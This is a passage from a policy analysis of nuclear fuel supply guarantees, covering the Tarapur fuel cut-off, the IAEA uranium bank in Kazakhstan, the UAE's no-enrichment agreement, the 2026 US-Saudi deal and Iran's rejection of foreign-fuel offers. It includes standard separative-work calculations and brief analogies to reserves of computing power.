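In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, not from Tarapur. The United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group and, a few years later, halted nuclear exports to India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011). The legal basis for the halt was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear facilities a condition of American fuel exports, except to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. India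 had accepted safeguards at Tarapur but not at all its facilities.

Shipments slowed even before the act passed. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Parliament of India (1978) in March that a consignment due the previous September had run late because Congress was considering the bill. President Jimmy Carter had promised the parliament in January that the fuel would come, and his administration recommended that the next export licence go ahead. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that issues such licences, reportedly delayed releasing the uranium. India needed the cooperation of the president, the commission and Congress, and Carter's promise did not commit the other two.

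By April 1981 the foreign minister was answering questions in the Parliament of India (1981) about reports that Washington would end the agreement altogether. France took over the supply, and its first fuel reached India in May 1983. China and Russia later supplied the station. Business India (1993) reports that American deliveries ended in 1983, ten years before the agreement was due to expire, and objects that the United States applied the 1978 act retroactively.

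India found new sources of fuel, but American spare parts were harder to replace. Business India blames the embargo on parts for a cut in each reactor's rated output from 210 to 160 megawatts, a loss that a uranium reserve could not have prevented.

The two governments also disagreed about the spent fuel. India claimed the right to extract plutonium from it and, once the agreement expired in 1993, to use that plutonium for any purpose, including weapons. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) argued that the United States could prevent the extraction and that the 1993 expiry would not give India free use of the plutonium. The 1963 text gives some support to each side. Reprocessing in India required both governments to agree that safeguards would work, which in effect gave the United States a veto. But India owned the fuel, and the IAEA's safeguards agreement for Tarapur lasted only as long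 as the 1963 agreement did.

As the expiry date approached, India's Atomic Energy Commission announced that India would be free to reprocess, and an American official denied this, according to a news report reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education. In 2010 the two countries agreed on terms under which India may reprocess American-origin fuel in plants under IAEA safeguards, according to Harvey's *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications*. The terms gave India a lawful way to reprocess that fuel but did not settle who had been right about the expired agreement.

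India tried to protect itself against another fuel cut-off when it negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States in the 2000s. According to Outlook India's *The Heart of the Matter*, India agreed in March 2006 to lifetime safeguards on its civilian plants in return for a lifetime supply of fuel. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, objects that India still obtained no binding guarantee against a cut-off like the one at Tarapur. He adds that a new cut-off could harm India more than the old one did, because if the United States suspended its consent to reprocessing, India could not reprocess even fuel from other countries that it had used in American-built reactors.

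### Thirteen years from pledge to delivery

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international uranium reserve in 1953, in the speech that led to the IAEA's creation. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel assurances until 2012, counts about a dozen new proposals in the four years after the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a fresh approach in 2003. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposed the plan that produced the bank. In September 2006 it offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that the IAEA raise another $100 million.

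Governments took until March 2009 to match the offer. *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, by Horner, reports that NTI had set a two-year deadline and extended it three times. The United States gave about $49 million, the European Union €24.4 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. Kazakhstan later added $400,000 and in-kind contributions. Kuwait and the Emirates had no reactors at the time, so they were paying as possible customers.

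The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the bank on 3 December 2010, with 28 votes in favour, six abstentions and Pakistan absent. Only Kazakhstan offered a site, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the east of the country. Negotiating the host agreement still took nearly three and a half years, which Rauf blames on both sides' inexperience and the IAEA's demands. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the agreement on 27 August 2015. Kazakhstan leases the storage facility to the IAEA for one euro a year and handles its security.

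Governments usually attach consent rights to nuclear material they export, so the buyer must ask before passing it on. Some supplier states wanted the IAEA to accept this condition on the uranium it bought for the bank. The IAEA's staff objected because a state that had lost its supply might then need permission from the government that had cut it off. Rauf urged the agency to buy only from sellers who waived these rights. The model contract for customers still contains a clause about the IAEA's obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. Rauf thinks the clause refers to the IAEA's own rules rather than national export controls, and an internal IAEA note from 2012 supports this interpretation. The purchase contracts might settle the matter, but he complains that the agency treated its procurement as confidential.

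The IAEA eventually bought from two companies. France's Orano delivered 32 cylinders on 17 October 2019, and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered the remaining 28 on 10 December. The French consignment travelled for more than four weeks by truck, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan, according to the IAEA (2019). The second consignment was Kazakh uranium that a Russian plant had enriched, as the IAEA reported in December. Russia had enriched the uranium in nearly half the cylinders, and all 60 had crossed Russian territory.

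Kazakhstan is landlocked, so uranium leaving the bank for a distant customer must cross a neighbouring country. The IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015 that bars Russia from interfering with the cargo or taxing it. It signed one with China in April 2017, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. With two routes, neither neighbour can block the bank's shipments alone. But both are major sellers of reactors and fuel, and a customer in dispute with one would depend on the other.

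### How a state would obtain the uranium

The IAEA sets out the procedure, which runs in this order:

1. Exceptional circumstances disrupt the supply of low-enriched uranium to a power reactor.
2. The state fails to find a replacement on the market, from another government or by any other means.
3. The state shows that its safeguards are in good standing. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The IAEA's latest annual report must have found no diversion of declared material, and the Board must have no safeguards problem in that state under consideration.
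4. The Director General decides whether the request meets these criteria and keeps the Board informed.
5. The state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
6. The Ulba plant sends the cylinders by train to a factory that can turn the uranium into fuel.

The word "exceptional" excludes ordinary business disputes. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, described the bank as a remedy for an "unforeseen, non-commercial disruption" in his *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*. This test would be hard to apply in a case like Bushehr's late fuel, where the supplier's motive remained unclear. The Director General would have to judge the dispute or wait for the motive to become obvious.

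The safeguards test is even stricter. India has placed only some of its facilities under safeguards, so it could not draw on the bank, as Horner confirms. Iran was also ineligible when the Board approved the scheme. Iran's foreign minister said the country would accept a fuel bank if the bank had a branch in Iran, according to Iran Times. Iran's other complaint about foreign supply concerns Eurodif, a French-based enrichment company in which it held a stake.

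The bank therefore offers little protection against a cut-off over suspected proliferation. A supplier that suspects a customer of seeking weapons will probably raise the matter at the IAEA, and the customer loses access to the bank once the Board takes it up. The bank is designed to protect a state with a clean record whose supplier stops deliveries for another reason, such as a war, a change of government or a trade dispute. Such cases are possible, but the two grievances that customers cite most, India's and Iran's, are not among them.

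The Board approved the criteria in advance and does not vote on each request. This favours the customer, because a supplier government cannot defeat a request simply by gathering votes against it. The supplier government could still obstruct the request by persuading the Board to take up a safeguards question about the applicant.

A state that receives the uranium may use it only to make fuel for a power reactor. It needs the IAEA's agreement to enrich it further, reprocess it or send it elsewhere. The model contract extends such controls to the plutonium that forms in the fuel. Rauf considers the terms more stringent than any national export control. The customer keeps the spent fuel but may not reprocess it without the IAEA's consent. This resembles the American position at Tarapur, except that consent comes from an international body instead of the supplier.

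### What ninety tonnes would buy

Suppose a country has one 1,000-megawatt reactor and its supplier stops deliveries for reasons the IAEA accepts. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, the bank holds 90 tonnes, enough to fill such a reactor's core once or to supply three reloads. With one 30-tonne reload a year, the country could run its reactor for three years while it looked for another supplier.

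The bank would be of limited use to a larger nuclear programme. Two such reactors would exhaust it in eighteen months, and ten would need 300 tonnes a year, more than three times the entire reserve. Rauf notes that the market provides more than 380 reloads a year, which puts the bank's stock below 1% of the world's annual consumption. An American official told Horner that the plan was for countries whose programmes were "just starting out".

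The customer also has to pay for the uranium before it leaves the store, at the cost of replacing it rather than the price the IAEA originally paid. If the same crisis had driven up the market price, the customer would bear the increase. In 2010, $150 million looked like enough to buy 60 to 80 tonnes, or roughly $1.9 million to $2.5 million a tonne. At those prices a 30-tonne reload would cost between $56 million and $75 million, before transport and fabrication.

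Even then, it would not have fuel, because the cylinders contain uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must still make into assemblies designed for the particular reactor. The IAEA's procedure ends with delivery to such a factory, and none of its conditions requires a factory to accept the work.

Fuel assemblies of different designs are not interchangeable, and Rosatom owns the specifications of those at Bushehr. If Russia cut off a customer with a similar reactor, the customer could meet every IAEA condition and buy 30 tonnes of uranium from the bank, but it would still have to ask Rosatom to make the uranium into fuel, and Rosatom could refuse.

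A second fabricator would solve the problem only if it already had a tested design for that reactor and a licence from the customer's nuclear regulator. Preparing a new fabricator in an emergency could take longer than the reactor's remaining fuel would last. The IAEA could stock finished assemblies, but it would need a different set for each reactor design, and many would never be used. Contracts with alternative fabricators would be cheaper, and a state worried about its supplier can sign them without the IAEA.

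Rauf described a plan to divide the stock among three enrichment levels, 4.95%, 3.2% and 1.6%, so that it could serve as many reactor types as possible. But Rosatom's *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015) mentioned only 4.95%. Uranium at that level suits many reloads, and a factory can dilute it for reactors that need lower enrichment.

### Reserves in Russia and America, and a British promise

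Three governments have created assurances of their own, and Russia's opened first. Russia keeps 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia, at its own expense and under IAEA safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International put the value at about $250 million. A state applies to the IAEA, which sells it the uranium at the market price, and the proceeds pay for restocking. According to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, Russia would ship the uranium to St Petersburg, where ownership would pass to the IAEA and then immediately to the customer.

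Under the British scheme, the supplier's government promises not to interrupt enrichment services for non-commercial reasons, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011). This directly addresses what happened at Tarapur, where a government intervened between a customer and its supplier. But it helps only customers with an enrichment contract in a country that has made the promise. The scheme also has no stock of uranium, so a customer has nothing to fall back on if a later government breaks the promise.

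The US government owns the American reserve, which took effect in August 2011. The IAEA lists it separately from the Russian and British schemes, which the Board approved, and does not state its size. A foreign customer would need an American export licence, the same requirement that caused problems for Tarapur's fuel supply.

| Scheme | Owner and size | Main conditions for release | Who could stop it |
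|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | IAEA; 90 tonnes | Exceptional disruption, no other source, safeguards in good standing | The Director General; in practice also Russia and China if both closed their transit routes |
| Angarsk reserve | Russia until handover; 120 tonnes | Disruption with no technical or commercial cause, safeguards in good standing | The Director General; Russia, if it broke its agreement and kept the uranium |
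| British guarantee | No stock | An existing enrichment contract, and the IAEA's criteria | The British government, if it broke its promise |
| American reserve | US government; the IAEA gives no size | US approval and an export licence | The US government |

Russia has given the IAEA authority to transfer the Angarsk uranium, so it formally has no veto. But the uranium is on Russian soil, and a customer in a dispute with Russia could hardly rely on it. The IAEA bank is the only one of the four with stock outside the territory of a major enrichment supplier. This gives it an advantage over the larger Angarsk reserve, although the transit routes reduce that advantage. Anyone setting up a compute reserve on the same rules would face a similar choice about where to put the chips.

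### The objection from developing states

The Angarsk reserve was the first of these schemes to reach a vote, on 27 November 2009. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against it. A diplomat told Horner that the states withholding support feared it would erode their rights to civilian nuclear work under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

They had grounds for suspicion, because some early fuel-bank proposals would have required customers to give up enrichment. Even without that condition, a guaranteed supply might lead suppliers to ask why a state still wants an enrichment plant and to treat its answer as evidence of bad intentions. Some IAEA members therefore rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful technologies on the grounds of their alleged "sensitivity". The IAEA's staff replied that the Board itself had long classified enrichment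 and reprocessing as sensitive when it approved technical assistance.

The plan for the IAEA bank addressed the legal objection by stating that members' rights, including the right to build or expand their own fuel production, "shall remain intact". A state could receive uranium from the bank without giving up its current fuel cycle or its right to develop one later. The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, presented the bank as a step that would protect every state's right to peaceful nuclear energy, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA agrees on establishment of int'l nuclear fuel bank* (2010).

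No state voted against the bank in December 2010, but none of the eight that had opposed Angarsk voted for it. Three of them (Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia) had left the Board, four (Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela) abstained, and Pakistan was absent. India and Kenya, which had abstained in 2009, now voted in favour. Abstentions rose to eight in the vote on the British guarantee three months later, when Peru and Singapore joined the six states that had abstained on the bank.

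The Board's reply is convincing on the law, since the bank takes no right away from anyone and a state that ignores it is no worse off under the treaty. The reply is weaker on the politics, because American officials were open about wanting fewer enrichment plants. The concession also had a drawback for the bank's sponsors, because a customer gives up nothing in advance and can keep the uranium supply as insurance while it builds an enrichment plant. The sponsors chose to rely on persuasion because insisting on renunciation would have lost them the votes.

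### An unused reserve

The operator of the Ulba plant said that nobody had requested uranium from the bank since it became fully operational in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. No request has been reported since the article either. By itself, this is weak evidence that the bank has failed, because the IAEA designed it for rare use.

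A better measure is whether the bank has persuaded any state not to enrich. NTI argued in 2015 that states without such a back-up could be driven to develop their own enrichment, and Buffett hoped his money would reduce that risk. No government is on record as having given up enrichment because of the bank. The Emirates, which helped pay for it, had decided not to enrich before the Board approved it. Mehr News reported that Anton Khlopkov, who heads a research centre on energy and security in Moscow, called the bank an incentive for newcomers to refrain, but no guarantee that they would.

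The fuel bank's effect on whether states pursue enrichment may be impossible to observe, because a government that never seriously considers enrichment seldom announces why, and the bank could be one of several reasons. But its influence is probably small, because world enrichment capacity already exceeded demand when Rauf wrote, so most states could buy fuel easily without a reserve. The states most determined to enrich either fail the bank's safeguards test or want something that a fuel supply can't give them.

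Keeping the bank open costs its members little. In 2015 the IAEA expected the $150 million to cover the purchase and the first ten years of operation. By 2019 it expected the money to cover at least twenty years, and Jawerth says it should last until 2036. Uranium and enrichment were cheap when the agency signed its purchase contracts in 2018, which probably explains much of the difference. The IAEA's regular budget does not pay for the bank, and a customer pays only enough to replace the uranium it takes, so after 2036 the bank will need new donations or another source of income.

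The host agreement was also for ten years, according to Rauf. The bank was still operating more than ten years after the signing. In December 2025, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi praised its successful operation, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and the IAEA Reaffirm Commitment to Further Strengthening Multifaceted Cooperation* (2025).

In May 2026 Grossi said that Kazakhstan was open to taking Iran's highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). The fuel bank could not simply add this uranium to its stock, because Iran had enriched about 440 kilograms to 60%, far above the limit for low-enriched uranium. Al Bayan reports that specialists think such a transfer would need a separate legal agreement, new facilities and new money.

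Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave many customers a reason to change suppliers, and they did so without using the bank. They did not meet its conditions, because most wanted to stop buying from Russia before Russia stopped selling, and other companies could enrich uranium for them. Several did lack a second source of fuel assemblies for their Russian-designed reactors. Ukraine turned to the American manufacturer Westinghouse, and its nuclear operator signed another series of agreements with the company in mid-2025, according to Bellona (2025). Czech, Bulgarian and Finnish operators also ordered Westinghouse fuel.

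The change has been slow. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the Euratom Supply Agency, the European Union body that oversees nuclear fuel supply, described significant progress in moving away from Russia but an unfinished task. In January 2026 the US energy department allocated $2.7 billion to expand enrichment at home, according to Bellona (2026). The United States had hoped the fuel bank would make it unnecessary for other countries to build enrichment plants, but it paid for more plants at home when it came to distrust a foreign supplier.

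## The Emirates gave up enrichment for supply and Iran refused

The United Arab Emirates and Iran both run nuclear power plants on foreign fuel. Outside powers proposed that both countries buy fuel abroad and forgo enrichment. The Emirates accepted in 2009 and put their promise into a binding agreement with the United States. Iran rejected every proposal that would have ended enrichment on its soil. The Emirati promise has since become less secure, because in 2026 the United States opened a route to enrichment for Saudi Arabia.

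### A firm promise in return for a best effort

American law requires a cooperation agreement, called a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before significant nuclear exports. The Emirates chose a South Korean company to build their plant at Barakah but still needed a 123 agreement because the reactor design contains American technology, according to The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026).

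The Emirati government announced in April 2008 that it would not enrich or reprocess. The United States and the Emirates signed a first version of their nuclear cooperation agreement in January 2009, then reopened it after President Barack Obama took office, mainly to turn this policy into a legal obligation. Article 7 of the final text, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), bars the Emirates from having an enrichment or reprocessing plant on their territory or carrying out related activities there. No U.S. partner had accepted such a ban in this kind of agreement before. A 2009 Emirati law also prohibits enrichment and reprocessing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

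If the Emirates break the promise, the United States may stop cooperating, end the agreement on 90 days' notice and demand the return of what it supplied, at fair market value. The agreement runs for thirty years, but the ban continues after that for as long as American-supplied material or equipment in the country remains usable.

The American commitments are weaker. Washington "shall endeavor" to take whatever steps are necessary and feasible to ensure a reliable fuel supply, and will consider feasible ways to help with spent fuel. A future administration could cut supplies and argue that continuing them was not feasible. The text is better for the Emirates than the Tarapur agreement was for India in one respect. When the two governments decide how much fuel the Emirates may hold, they must consider the constraints of giving up enrichment, which is an argument for a generous stockpile.

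The agreement also lets the United States, in exceptional circumstances, require the Emirates to send spent fuel to America or a third country, but it does not oblige the United States to take the fuel if the Emirates ask. The Emirates may ship spent fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, but they need American consent before any separated plutonium comes back.

Article 7 covers any enrichment plant on Emirati soil, whoever builds it, so buying one from France would put the Emirates in breach even though France is not a party to the agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, critics objected in 2009 that the restriction did not apply to other suppliers, such as France.

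### Spreading the risk at Barakah

The Emirates did not rely on the American promise alone. In August 2012 the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) signed contracts with six companies, worth about $3 billion and intended to cover the plant's first fifteen years. ENEC's *Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation Awards Nuclear Fuel Supply Contracts* (2012) gives the division of work:

| Company | Uranium | Conversion | Enrichment |
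|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium One (Canada) | Yes | | |
| Rio Tinto (Britain) | Yes | | |
| ConverDyn (United States) | | Yes | |
| Urenco (Britain) | | | Yes |
| Tenex (Russia) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Areva (France) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If any one of these governments blocked its company's deliveries, at least one other contractor could do the same step. Arranging this backup takes diplomacy, because most supplier countries want an agreement between governments before their companies can bid. By 2012 the Emirates had signed six such agreements and were negotiating another with Russia, according to The National's *Dh11b uranium deals bring electricity from atomic power a step closer*.

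The weak point in the Emirates' supply chain was the last step, because one South Korean factory made all the enriched uranium into fuel assemblies. ENEC has since signed a contract with the French company Framatome, which has supplied more than 6,000 assemblies for reactors of related design, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *ENEC and Framatome sign nuclear fuel supply agreement*. The contract gives the Emirates a second source of finished fuel, which the IAEA's fuel bank cannot provide. Framatome will make the assemblies in the United States, however, so the Emirates will depend less on South Korea but somewhat more on the US government.

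### What Saudi Arabia's agreement does to the bargain

The Emirates also wanted protection against a neighbour getting a better deal. In a minute attached to the 2009 agreement, the United States confirmed that the Emirates' terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, an assurance that Saudi Arabia has now tested.

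In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced a framework for nuclear cooperation, and the Trump administration sent Congress a report on the planned agreement. The report listed enrichment among the possible areas of cooperation but did not explicitly promise it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. The two countries' energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026. President Trump then said it barred enrichment, according to IntelliNews' *Trump says Saudi nuclear deal bars enrichment, ties it to Abraham Accords*.

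The text sent to Congress on 24 August contradicts him. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) quotes a provision under which uranium covered by the agreement may be enriched "if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study. The initial ceiling is 5% uranium-235, and a second study could raise it to 20%. Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run in Saudi Arabia without giving Saudis access to the centrifuges. The United States has never provided such a plant to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Saudi Arabia also does not have to accept the Additional Protocol, an IAEA agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. The Emirates had to bring theirs into force before receiving American nuclear exports.

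So Saudi Arabia has no unconditional right to enrich, but it has a route to enrichment that Article 7 closes to the Emirates. This makes the Saudi terms more favourable, even if the study finds against a plant. In early December 2026 AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to enter into force later that month, but warned that the next Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could make it difficult to carry out. Trump has also said that approval depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, although the text contains no such condition.

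Several accounts describe the Emirati clause as a right to renegotiate. Its actual effect is more limited:

1. The Emirates may ask for full details of the improved terms. The United States must provide them as far as its own law and its agreement with the other state allow.
2. The Emirates may then ask for consultations on "the possibility of amending" the agreement to restore equal terms.
3. The agreement changes only if both governments consent.

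Even the disclosure could be incomplete, because two side letters to the Saudi agreement are confidential. If Washington agreed to equal treatment, the Emirates would get only what Saudi Arabia has, which is a study and possibly permission later. An amended agreement would also have to go to Congress, and the Emirates would have to change their own law before building anything.

There is no public sign that the Emirates have invoked the clause. After the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to keep enriching, members of Congress asked whether the Emirates wanted to be released from their pledge. The head of the US nuclear security agency said he knew of no such request, according to Arab News' *UAE has ‘right to enrich uranium’*. The Iran deal would not have triggered the clause anyway, because it wasn't an American agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation, as the Saudi agreement is.

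A government that offers computing power in return for restraint should expect customers to ask for a similar guarantee of equal terms. Any concession to one customer would then reopen its agreements with the others, so the supplier would have to decide in advance whether the guarantee required it to match the concession or only to discuss it.

### How Iran came to distrust foreign fuel

In the mid-1970s Iran, under the Shah, acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a consortium building a large enrichment plant at Tricastin in France, and lent $1 billion for the construction. The stake gave Iran the right to buy a tenth of the plant's output. After the 1979 revolution the new government stopped its payments. It later claimed its share of the uranium, but France refused to deliver it. The two countries settled their financial dispute in 1991, when France agreed to repay the loan with interest.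 Iran kept its indirect stake but never received any enriched uranium.

Iranian officials cite Eurodif as proof that owning part of a foreign plant does not guarantee supply. But Iran had also broken its own payment commitments, and the missing uranium caused no power cuts because Iran had no working power reactor in the 1980s. Still, Iran was a shareholder and could not get the plant's uranium once relations between the governments had collapsed, so any later offer of a joint enrichment company would be compared with Eurodif.

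Iran's loss of fuel for its research reactor in Tehran was smaller but had more practical effect. The United States had supplied the reactor, which made medical isotopes, and stopped supplying its fuel after the revolution. Argentina provided a replacement load in the early 1990s, but by 2009 that fuel was running low and Iran again sought a supplier.

### Twenty years of offers

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002. From 2005, other governments repeatedly offered Iran fuel or enrichment abroad to resolve the dispute.

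| Date | Main terms | Could Iran enrich at home? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Britain, France and Germany offer assured fuel for a commitment to forgo fuel-cycle work | No | Iran refuses |
| Late 2005 to March 2006 | A joint company enriches Iranian uranium in Russia | No | Iran refuses after months of talks |
| June 2006 | A share in a Russian plant and a reserve of up to five years' fuel | No, at least until confidence returned | Iran refuses to suspend enrichment |
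| October 2009 | Iran exports 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium and receives research-reactor fuel | Yes | Talks fail over timing and custody |
| May 2010 | The same amount waits in Turkey until the fuel arrives | Yes | Iran agrees, Western powers object |
| July 2015 | Iran limits enrichment and its uranium stock in return for sanctions relief | Yes | Agreed and carried out |
| May 2025 | A regional consortium supplies enriched uranium | Only for a transitional period | Iran refuses |

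Russia's proposal would have let Iran turn its ore into uranium gas at home and ship the gas to a jointly owned plant in Russia. Iran would have had a financial share but no access to the centrifuges. In February 2006 Aghazadeh, the Iranian nuclear chief who had signed the Bushehr fuel agreement a year earlier, announced an agreement in principle. But Iran also wanted to keep a small enrichment operation at home, which the proposal was meant to prevent. In March the Iranian foreign ministry said the plan was no longer on its agenda. A month later Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5%.

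In June 2006, China, Russia, the United States and the three European governments addressed the fear of a cut-off by offering Iran a reserve of five years' fuel. The reserve would have given Iran more time to find another supplier than the IAEA's fuel bank gives any customer. Iran said it was ready for serious talks but would not stop enriching first.

The fuel swap proposed in 2009 was a different kind of bargain because it would have left Iran's centrifuges running. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of its uranium, about three-quarters of its stock, to Russia, which would enrich it to just under 20%. France would then make about 120 kilograms of fuel for the Tehran reactor. Delivery would take roughly a year, during which Iran would have neither the uranium nor the fuel. Iranian politicians from rival camps attacked the plan, and the government asked for a simultaneous exchange on Iranian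 territory. The other side refused because it wanted the uranium out before Iran could use it for a bomb.

In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to deposit the 1,200 kilograms in Turkey. By then Iran's stock had grown to about 2,400 kilograms, so the shipment would have left half of it in Iran, enough for a weapon after further enrichment. Iran had also started enriching to nearly 20% and intended to continue. The United States, France and Russia raised these objections, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions in June. The failure of this supply deal did lead to more enrichment, as Iran went on to make its own fuel for the Tehran reactor and loaded the first Iranian-made plates in 2012.

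Unlike the swap, the 2015 deal physically removed uranium from Iran. That December, a ship took more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and Iran received natural uranium in exchange. Iran accepted a 300-kilogram limit on its remaining stock and an enrichment ceiling of 3.67%, but kept an enrichment plant. The Arms Control Association notes that President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 despite Iran's compliance. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

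In late May 2025 Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a proposal for a consortium with neighbouring states. According to press accounts, Iran could keep enriching uranium at low levels until the consortium was producing, and would then have to stop. Iranian officials were willing to discuss a consortium if it operated in Iran. In early June, nine days before Israel attacked Iran, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei rejected the American proposal. He said that nuclear power plants would be useless to a country that had to ask the United States for their fuel.

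The two wars did not end the dispute over Iranian enrichment. Trump has suggested that he wants a future deal to suspend Iran's enrichment for 15 to 20 years, according to a September 2026 analysis by the Arms Control Association. In July, De Guzman (2026) reported in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* that Washington was also still pressing Iran to hand over its enriched uranium. The Saudi agreement makes both demands harder to defend, because Iran has long refused restrictions that other states without nuclear weapons do not face.

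### How much enrichment a reactor needs

Iran says it needs enrichment to fuel its power plants. This claim can be checked using the separative work unit, the industry's measure of the effort needed to split uranium into richer and poorer parts.

Take one kilogram of fuel at 3.6% uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.711%, and suppose the plant discards leftovers, called tails, at 0.3%. Keeping the total amount of uranium-235 constant gives the amount of natural uranium required:

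(3.6 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) = 8.03 kg

That leaves 7.03 kilograms of tails. The work depends on a value function for each concentration x:

V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) ÷ x)

Its values are 3.05 for the fuel, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for natural uranium. The work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

3.05 + (7.03 × 5.77) − (8.03 × 4.87) ≈ 4.5 units

A common estimate is that a 1,000-megawatt reactor uses 27 tonnes of fuel a year, which would take about 120,000 units at 3.6% enrichment. Bushehr probably needs less, about 18 to 22 tonnes a year, or 80,000 to 100,000 units at the same enrichment. But reloads are often richer than that. At 4.4%, each kilogram takes about six units, so 20 tonnes would also take about 120,000 units, which makes 120,000 a reasonable guide to Bushehr's annual needs.

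Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, produces at most about one unit a year. On that generous assumption, its capacity compares with the reload as follows:

| Stage | Centrifuges | Units a year | Time to enrich one reload |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 40 years |
| Before the 2015 deal | About 19,000 installed, roughly half running | About 20,000 if all had run | 6 years |
| Under the 2015 deal | 5,060 enriching | 5,000 | 24 years |
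| Aghazadeh's 2007 target | 50,000 | 50,000 | More than 2 years |

By mid-2025 Iran had installed many newer centrifuges, each several times as productive as the older ones. Estimates put its capacity in the tens of thousands of units, probably still too little to keep Bushehr running. The June 2025 strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants, and because inspectors cannot visit them, nobody outside Iran can say reliably what still works.

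A weapon needs much less work than that. Producing 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 4,800 units when the plant starts from natural uranium. The 5,060 centrifuges allowed by the 2015 deal would have needed 24 years to fuel Bushehr once but only about a year to make material for a bomb. Starting from partly enriched uranium shortens the time further.

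Enriching uranium at home would not have made Iran self-sufficient either. A 27-tonne reload requires about 217 tonnes of natural uranium, far more than Iran's mines produce in a year, and Rosatom controls the design of Bushehr's fuel assemblies. Iran's stake in Eurodif would have covered its needs much more easily. Eurodif's Tricastin plant could produce almost 11 million units of enrichment a year, and a tenth of that was enough for about nine reloads.

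### Why the answers differed

Both countries could save money by buying fuel. ENEC expected its $3 billion of contracts to support up to 450 million megawatt-hours of electricity, or less than $7 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, a reactor like Bushehr would use about $50 million of enriched uranium a year, far less than the oil revenue Iran lost to sanctions over its enrichment programme. On cost alone, the Emirates would have been more likely than Iran to enrich, because their four larger reactors need roughly 680,000 units a year by the same calculation, more than five times as much as Bushehr.

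Distrust explains more, because Iran had lost access to Eurodif's uranium and to American research-reactor fuel, and it later waited years for Russia's first delivery to Bushehr. The Emirates had no such history and could contract with several companies from the start. But distrust does not explain why Iran built Natanz in secret, when a declared plant under safeguards would have been legal. Nor does it explain why Iran refused to suspend enrichment when other governments offered a five-year fuel reserve, although Iran could reply that it distrusted those governments.

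National prestige mattered in both countries. The Emirates would gain it by becoming the first Arab country with nuclear power, the researcher Nour Eid told DW, and a reactor running on imported fuel was enough for that. Iranian governments celebrated enrichment itself as a national achievement, so a share in a plant abroad could not replace it. The dispute probably added to the prestige of enrichment, because after years of sanctions, closing the centrifuge halls would have looked like surrender, whatever their value as a source of fuel.

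Iran's enrichment programme was always too small to fuel a power reactor but large enough to supply a bomb, which best fits an interest in a weapons option. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear explosives until the end of 2003. Iran's later stock of uranium enriched to 60% has no use in its power plant. This does not prove that its leaders had decided to build a weapon. They may have wanted to be able to build one later, or to have something to trade for sanctions relief, and in 2015 they did trade away most of their enriched uranium. Every deal they accepted let them keep centrifuges, which would have served either purpose.

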